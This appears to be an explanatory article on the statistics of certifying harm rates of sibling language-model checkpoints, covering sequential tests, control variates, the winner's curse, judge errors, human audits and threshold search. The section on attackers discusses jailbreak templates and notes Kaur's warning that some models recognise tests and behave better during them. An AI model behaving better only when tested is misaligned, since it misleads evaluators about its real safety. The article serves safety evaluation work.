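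A version of the betting test lets the developer stop at any time. The gambler now bets against the claim that the checkpoint's harm rate is at least 1%. If the gambler stakes everything on each prompt, a harmless response multiplies the money by 1/0.99 and a harmful one loses it all. The gambler then reaches $20 after 299 harmless responses, the same number as in the fixed test. A gambler who stakes only half needs 595 harmless responses, but can recover from each harmful one with about 138 more.

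Tests of this kind can't rule out very rare harms. Kaur asks how strongly a clean result favours a given harm rate over one twice as high. With 520 prompts, the size of the widely used AdvBench set, a clean result favours 0.5% over 1% by a factor of about 14, but 0.05% over 0.1% by a factor of only 1.3. Even with 100,000 prompts, the factor is less than 2 if the higher rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000. Kaur argues that developers need other kinds of evidence for harms that rare.

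### Using a sibling whose harm rate is known

Correlation can help if the developer already knows one sibling's harm rate from a large test, perhaps because that sibling is the model now in use. Call it A, with known harm rate h_A, and let B be a new checkpoint. The developer tests B on a smaller set of prompts and looks up how A did on them. If A failed more often than usual, the prompts were probably harder than usual, so B's observed rate is probably too high as well. The corrected estimate is

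ĥ_B − β(ĥ_A − h_A)

where ĥ_A and ĥ_B are the observed harm rates on the smaller set. Statisticians call A's result a control variate. The best value of β is the covariance of the two outcomes divided by the variance of A's, and it multiplies the variance of the estimate by 1 − ρ², where ρ is the pull-level correlation. Tolochinsky and colleagues derive the same factor for PULSE, which uses predicted scores instead of a sibling's real ones.

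At a correlation of 0.49, which siblings reach with a prompt share of 0.5, the correction reduces the variance by 24%. This is about half the 49% reduction in the variance of their difference when two such siblings are tested on shared prompts. Suppose B has a harm rate of 5% and the developer wants to show that it is below 7%, with 95% confidence and an 80% chance of success. That takes about 910 prompts without the correction and 690 with it.

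The saving depends on already having A's responses. If the developer draws B's prompts at random from A's large test, the correction requires no additional pulls. Running A again on every prompt would double the number of pulls to save a quarter of the prompts.

When harm is rare, the maximum possible correlation is lower. For the rare-harm pair it is 0.70, so the variance falls by half at most. In the earlier example, where a few prompts account for most of the risk and the correlation is 0.34, the variance falls by 12%.

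The correction helps even less if B has produced no harmful responses. The developer can't estimate the covariance, because B has no failures to compare with A's. Assuming a covariance from earlier siblings would be risky. Suppose A's harm rate is 2% and the developer assumes that B can fail only on prompts where A also failed. Five harmless responses from B on those prompts would then be enough to conclude with 95% confidence that B fails on fewer than half of them, which puts its harm rate below 1%. But fine-tuning may have given B new failures among the 98% of prompts that A handled safely. Showing that these occur on fewer than 1% of prompts takes about 300 prompts, the same as testing B from scratch.

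### Why the winner looks safer than it is

The results used to pick the winner also give a misleadingly low estimate of its harm rate. Suppose ten checkpoints all have a true harm rate of 5% and each answers 500 prompts. Their observed rates will vary by chance, and the developer will pick the checkpoint with the lowest. If the checkpoints' outcomes are independent, that lowest rate will be about 3.5% on average. This selection bias is known as the winner's curse.

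Correlation reduces the bias, because luck that all the checkpoints share doesn't affect which one wins. With a correlation of 0.5, the lowest observed rate averages about 3.9%. But the usual 95% upper bound, calculated as if the developer had tested only the winner, would still be below the true rate roughly 25% of the time, compared with about 40% for independent checkpoints.

*Valuing Winners*, a 2026 paper on randomized experiments, finds that the bias is largest when samples are small and the options are nearly tied, and small when one option is clearly best. Sibling checkpoints will often be nearly tied. Chen and Li (2026), in *When the Winner's Curse Protects*, measured the bias for fine-tunes of two open models, Qwen3-8B and Mistral-7B. They repeatedly picked the most accurate of three checkpoints on 256 test items, then tested the winner on new items. The first test had overstated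 the winner's accuracy by an average of 1.3 to 3.3 percentage points, depending on the study.

Testing the winner on new prompts removes the bias. In the example with ten checkpoints, the selection takes 5,000 pulls and costs $9,200, and testing the winner on 500 new prompts adds $920. The developer could instead correct the original results by allowing each checkpoint a tenth of the 5% error probability. This correction is valid for any correlation, but it widens the margin of error from about 1.6 points to 2.5. Bringing the margin back to 1.6 would take about 1,230 prompts per checkpoint, for a total cost of more than $22,000.

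Reusing the selection results makes more sense when the developer has few candidates and the winner has produced no harmful responses. Splitting a 5% error probability evenly among five siblings gives each 1%, so bounding the winner's rate of harmful responses below 1% takes 459 harmless responses instead of 299. If the winner already gave that many during selection, the developer doesn't need a fresh test.

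Chen and Li show that the bias is useful later, when the developer trains an updated version of the winner and has to decide whether it is better. The winner's inflated score makes the update look worse by comparison, so a developer who reuses the old results is less likely to approve an update that is no better. Reusing them also saves evaluations, because only the update has to answer the old items. With 256 new evaluations, the developer can compare the two versions on 256 old items, but on only 128 items if both versions have to answer new ones.

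The test provably approves a useless update at most 5% of the time, however strongly the original candidates' results are correlated. On 112 earlier updates that all improved accuracy, it approved 99, while a test on fresh items approved 86. In two newer experiments, neither approach was clearly more accurate. The proof requires the developer to decide how to train the update before seeing the selection results. A developer who studies the winner's failures and trains the update to fix them breaks this condition and would need fresh prompts.

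### When the judge is wrong

A judge's mistakes matter much more for an absolute certificate than for a relative one. Let the true positive rate be the share of harmful responses that the judge flags, and the false positive rate the share of harmless ones that it flags by mistake. The harm rate according to the judge is then

false positive rate + (true positive rate − false positive rate) × true harm rate

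If the judge makes mistakes at the same rates for two checkpoints, its false positive rate cancels when the developer subtracts one measured harm rate from the other. The measured gap is smaller than the real one but has the right sign. A single checkpoint's measured harm rate still includes the false positives, so if the false positive rate is 2%, a checkpoint that never responds harmfully appears to have a harm rate of 2%.

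Chang and colleagues found much larger errors than this. The average non-refusal rate was 52.8% according to their judge, but a human audit of 400 responses lowered it to 27.8%, with a 95% interval of 23.0% to 32.4%. The judge caught nearly all the real non-refusals, but it also flagged about 37% of the refusals. At these error rates, a real gap of 10 points between two models would be measured as about 6 points. The correlations between models hardly changed after the correction. The advantage of siblings over separate runs on the same data fell from 0.173 to 0.168.

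The judge's mistakes don't always cancel, even between siblings. The table compares the judge's labels with the researchers' own for the two sibling pairs in their hand-labelled sample, with about 300 responses from each model.

| | Non-refusals according to the judge | Non-refusals according to humans |
|---|---|---|
| First pair | 49.3% and 45.3% | 26.7% and 28.6% |
| Second pair | 49.3% and 47.0% | 33.9% and 31.4% |

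In the second pair, the gap between the siblings' refusal rates is similar under the judge's labels and the human labels. In the first, the two sets of labels differ on which sibling refuses more often. With so few responses this could be chance, but the judge was also less precise on one sibling than on the other. Siblings trained on different data may phrase refusals less alike, which makes the judge's errors more likely to differ between them.

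A developer can measure the judge's error rates on a set of responses labelled by humans and adjust the threshold to account for them. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) turns this into a formal test. The test uses the formula above to convert the true threshold into the rate the judge should report at that threshold, then lowers this rate to allow for chance in both the judge's results and the estimates of its error rates. The checkpoint passes if the rate the judge reports is below the lowered rate.

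The method depends heavily on the number of human labels. Suppose a judge scores 10,000 responses, and its true positive rate of 95% and false positive rate of 2% were estimated from 500 human labels. For a threshold of 5%, the checkpoint passes if the judge flags fewer than about 5.5% of responses, which corresponds to a true harm rate of about 3.8%. With the 500 human labels alone, the cutoff would be an observed rate of about 3.4%. The 10,000 extra responses make the test only slightly less strict, and adding more would barely help, because most of the remaining uncertainty is about the false positive rate.

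For a threshold of 1%, using the judge makes certification harder. The cutoff falls to about 1.9%, which is below the judge's false positive rate, so a checkpoint that never responds harmfully would fail more often than it passed. The 500 human labels alone would certify that checkpoint, since 299 harmless responses are enough. Feng and colleagues derive the exact conditions under which adding the judge's scores improves on human labels alone.

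For rare harms, it seems better to have people recheck every response the judge flags, which removes false alarms and leaves only missed harm. If the judge catches at least 80% of harmful responses, 373 prompts with no confirmed harm are enough to bound the harm rate below 1% with 95% confidence. At a false positive rate of 2%, people would recheck only seven or eight responses. The developer still needs evidence that the judge catches 80%. Testing it on fourteen harmful responses and finding that it catches them all would support that figure with 95% confidence, although the two 95% statements together guarantee only 90%. A very safe checkpoint won't produce that many harmful responses, but a more harmful sibling might. Siblings with the same fine-tuning data often write nearly identical responses, so the judge would probably do about as well on both.

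### Choosing which responses people check

People can also check a sample drawn from all the responses, chosen to be as informative as possible. In *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing*, Gao, Hu and colleagues (2026) send a response to a person more often when the judges' scores leave the human label uncertain. Every response has some chance of being selected, and less likely ones get more weight, so the estimate is right on average even if the judges are biased. The judges' scores also serve as control variates, to reduce the estimate's variance. The resulting interval is valid whenever the developer stops sampling.

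On a dataset of human preferences between chatbots, this method needed about 870 human labels to reach an interval 10 percentage points wide, compared with about 1,100 for the best alternative. An interval that wide is far too imprecise for a 1% threshold, and the experiments don't include harms that rare.

A second judge model is a poor substitute for human checks, because different models often make the same mistakes. Even when Chang and colleagues' two judge models agreed, they were wrong between 5% and 9% of the time. Human labellers also disagree. The two researchers who labelled the sibling responses initially differed on 332 of 1,200, and in nearly half of these cases one saw a refusal and the other a harmless form of compliance. Changing what counts as a refusal may leave the ranking of checkpoints unchanged, but it can move a measured harm rate by many percentage points.

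### Test prompts, attackers and several kinds of harm

An absolute certificate applies only to prompts like those in the test. Suppose a checkpoint responds harmfully to 5% of malicious prompts and never to ordinary ones. If half of the test prompts are malicious, its harm rate is 2.5% and it fails a 1% threshold. If one in a hundred is malicious, its harm rate is 0.05% and it passes. The mix matters less for a relative certificate, because adding ordinary prompts that no checkpoint answers harmfully shrinks the gaps between checkpoints but doesn't change their order.

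A harm rate is also an average over single responses, while an attacker can try the same prompt many times. Two checkpoints with a harm rate of 1% can differ greatly under repeated attempts. If the first fails half the time on 2% of prompts and never on the others, a hundred attempts per prompt will get a harmful response only on that 2%. If the second fails 1% of the time on every prompt, a hundred attempts will get one on about 63% of prompts. Testing each prompt a few times doesn't distinguish these cases well. In *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026), 81.7% of the combinations of prompt and model produced no failure in three attempts, but a prompt that fails one time in ten would do the same 73% of the time.

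Skilled attackers adapt their prompts to the model, so the developer needs to test the winner with attacks adapted to it. The most effective attack on one sibling is not always the most effective on another. Chang and colleagues compared 91 jailbreak templates on siblings that differed only in the order of their fine-tuning examples, and the best template for one model was also the best for its sibling in 67% of pairs. Some of the mismatches were due to randomness in the models' responses, but a developer that attacks only one sibling may still miss the worst weakness of the one it deploys.

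Kaur points out that a failed attack is good evidence of safety only if the same attack would usually succeed against an unsafe model and fail against a safe one. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a team of attackers breaks 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. If the team fails to break a model, the odds that it is acceptable rise by a factor of nine. Getting the same shift from ordinary test prompts would take about 4,400 of them with no harmful response, if the choice is between harm rates of 0.1% and 0.05%. If the team also breaks 85% of acceptable models, its failure raises the odds by a factor of only 1.5. Kaur also warns that some models can recognise a test and behave better during it, a problem that more test prompts of the same kind would not solve.

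Most developers have to check several kinds of harm, such as help with weapons, fraud and self-harm, each with its own prompts and threshold. If a checkpoint must pass every test, each test can use the full 5% error probability, because an unsafe checkpoint has to pass the test for the harm it causes. But a safe checkpoint has more chances to fail. A checkpoint with a harm rate of 0.1% in each of ten categories has only about a 5% chance of getting through ten tests of 299 prompts without a harmful response. Allowing up to three harmful responses in 773 prompts per category raises its chance of passing to about 92%, but takes 7,730 prompts and costs about $14,200.

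### Balancing safety and usefulness

The examples so far assume that the candidates are equally useful. If they aren't, the safest one may simply refuse too many ordinary requests. The developer can set a minimum level of usefulness and look for the safest checkpoint that meets it, or set a maximum harm rate and look for the most useful checkpoint whose harm rate is below it.

Researchers study both versions as best feasible arm identification. Bian and Tan (2025), in *Asymptotically Optimal Linear Best Feasible Arm Identification with Fixed Budget*, assume that every pull gives a noisy measurement of both a reward and a cost. Their algorithm looks for the arm with the highest reward among those whose average cost is below a known threshold. As the budget grows, its probability of error falls at the fastest possible rate.

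Hu, Zhou and Hu (2026), in *Learning the Best Under Constraints*, prove a lower bound on the number of pulls for a fixed-confidence version of the problem, which shows what the pulls are needed for. The learner has to rule out each rival, either because it is worse than the winner or because it breaks the constraint, and evidence of both kinds adds up when both are true. The learner also has to show that the winner itself meets the constraint. When the constraint is a maximum harm rate, this means testing the winner against a fixed limit, so correlation between siblings can reduce the pulls needed to compare their usefulness but not those needed to test the winner's safety.

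### Finding any checkpoint that is safe enough

A developer who would accept any checkpoint with a harm rate below 5% only needs to find one that qualifies, or establish that none does, rather than identify the safest. *Closing the Gap on the Sample Complexity of 1-Identification* (Li and Cheung, 2026) studies this problem, which it calls 1-identification. The learner must name an arm (here, a checkpoint) that passes a known threshold or answer "None", and be right with probability at least 1 − δ.

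Finding a sibling below a harm threshold can take far fewer responses than finding the safest one. Suppose five siblings have harm rates of 1%, 1.2%, 1.4%, 8% and 8%. Separating the first from the second takes about 16,300 prompts if their failures are independent, and about 1,500 with the best possible correlation. To find any sibling below 5%, the developer can test them one at a time and deploy the first that produces at most four harmful responses in 229 prompts. Each sibling above the threshold has at most a 1% chance of passing, so the chance of deploying one is at most 5%. A sibling with a harm rate of 1% passes about 92% of the time. On average, the search takes fewer than 400 responses and costs less than $750.

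Li and Cheung show why the cost is lower in general. When at least one arm qualifies, the number of pulls needed is, apart from logarithmic factors, the smallest value over the qualified arms j of

log(1/δ) / Δⱼ² + H(j)

Here Δⱼ is the distance between arm j and the threshold, and H(j) measures how much sampling it takes to find a good candidate, which is usually less when many arms qualify. Only the first term grows with the required confidence, and it involves a single arm. In best-arm identification, the learner has to be equally confident about every rival. Running a best-arm algorithm with the threshold as an extra arm wastes pulls on comparing arms that are all good enough.

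If no checkpoint qualifies, the developer has to show that each one fails, so the number of prompts needed adds up over all the checkpoints. The total is still small when their harm rates are far above the threshold. A checkpoint with a harm rate of 20% produces its fifth harmful response after about 25 prompts on average, and the developer can stop testing it there. Because sibling checkpoints often have similar harm rates, they may well all pass or all fail, and after several failures it may be better to change the training than to test another sibling.
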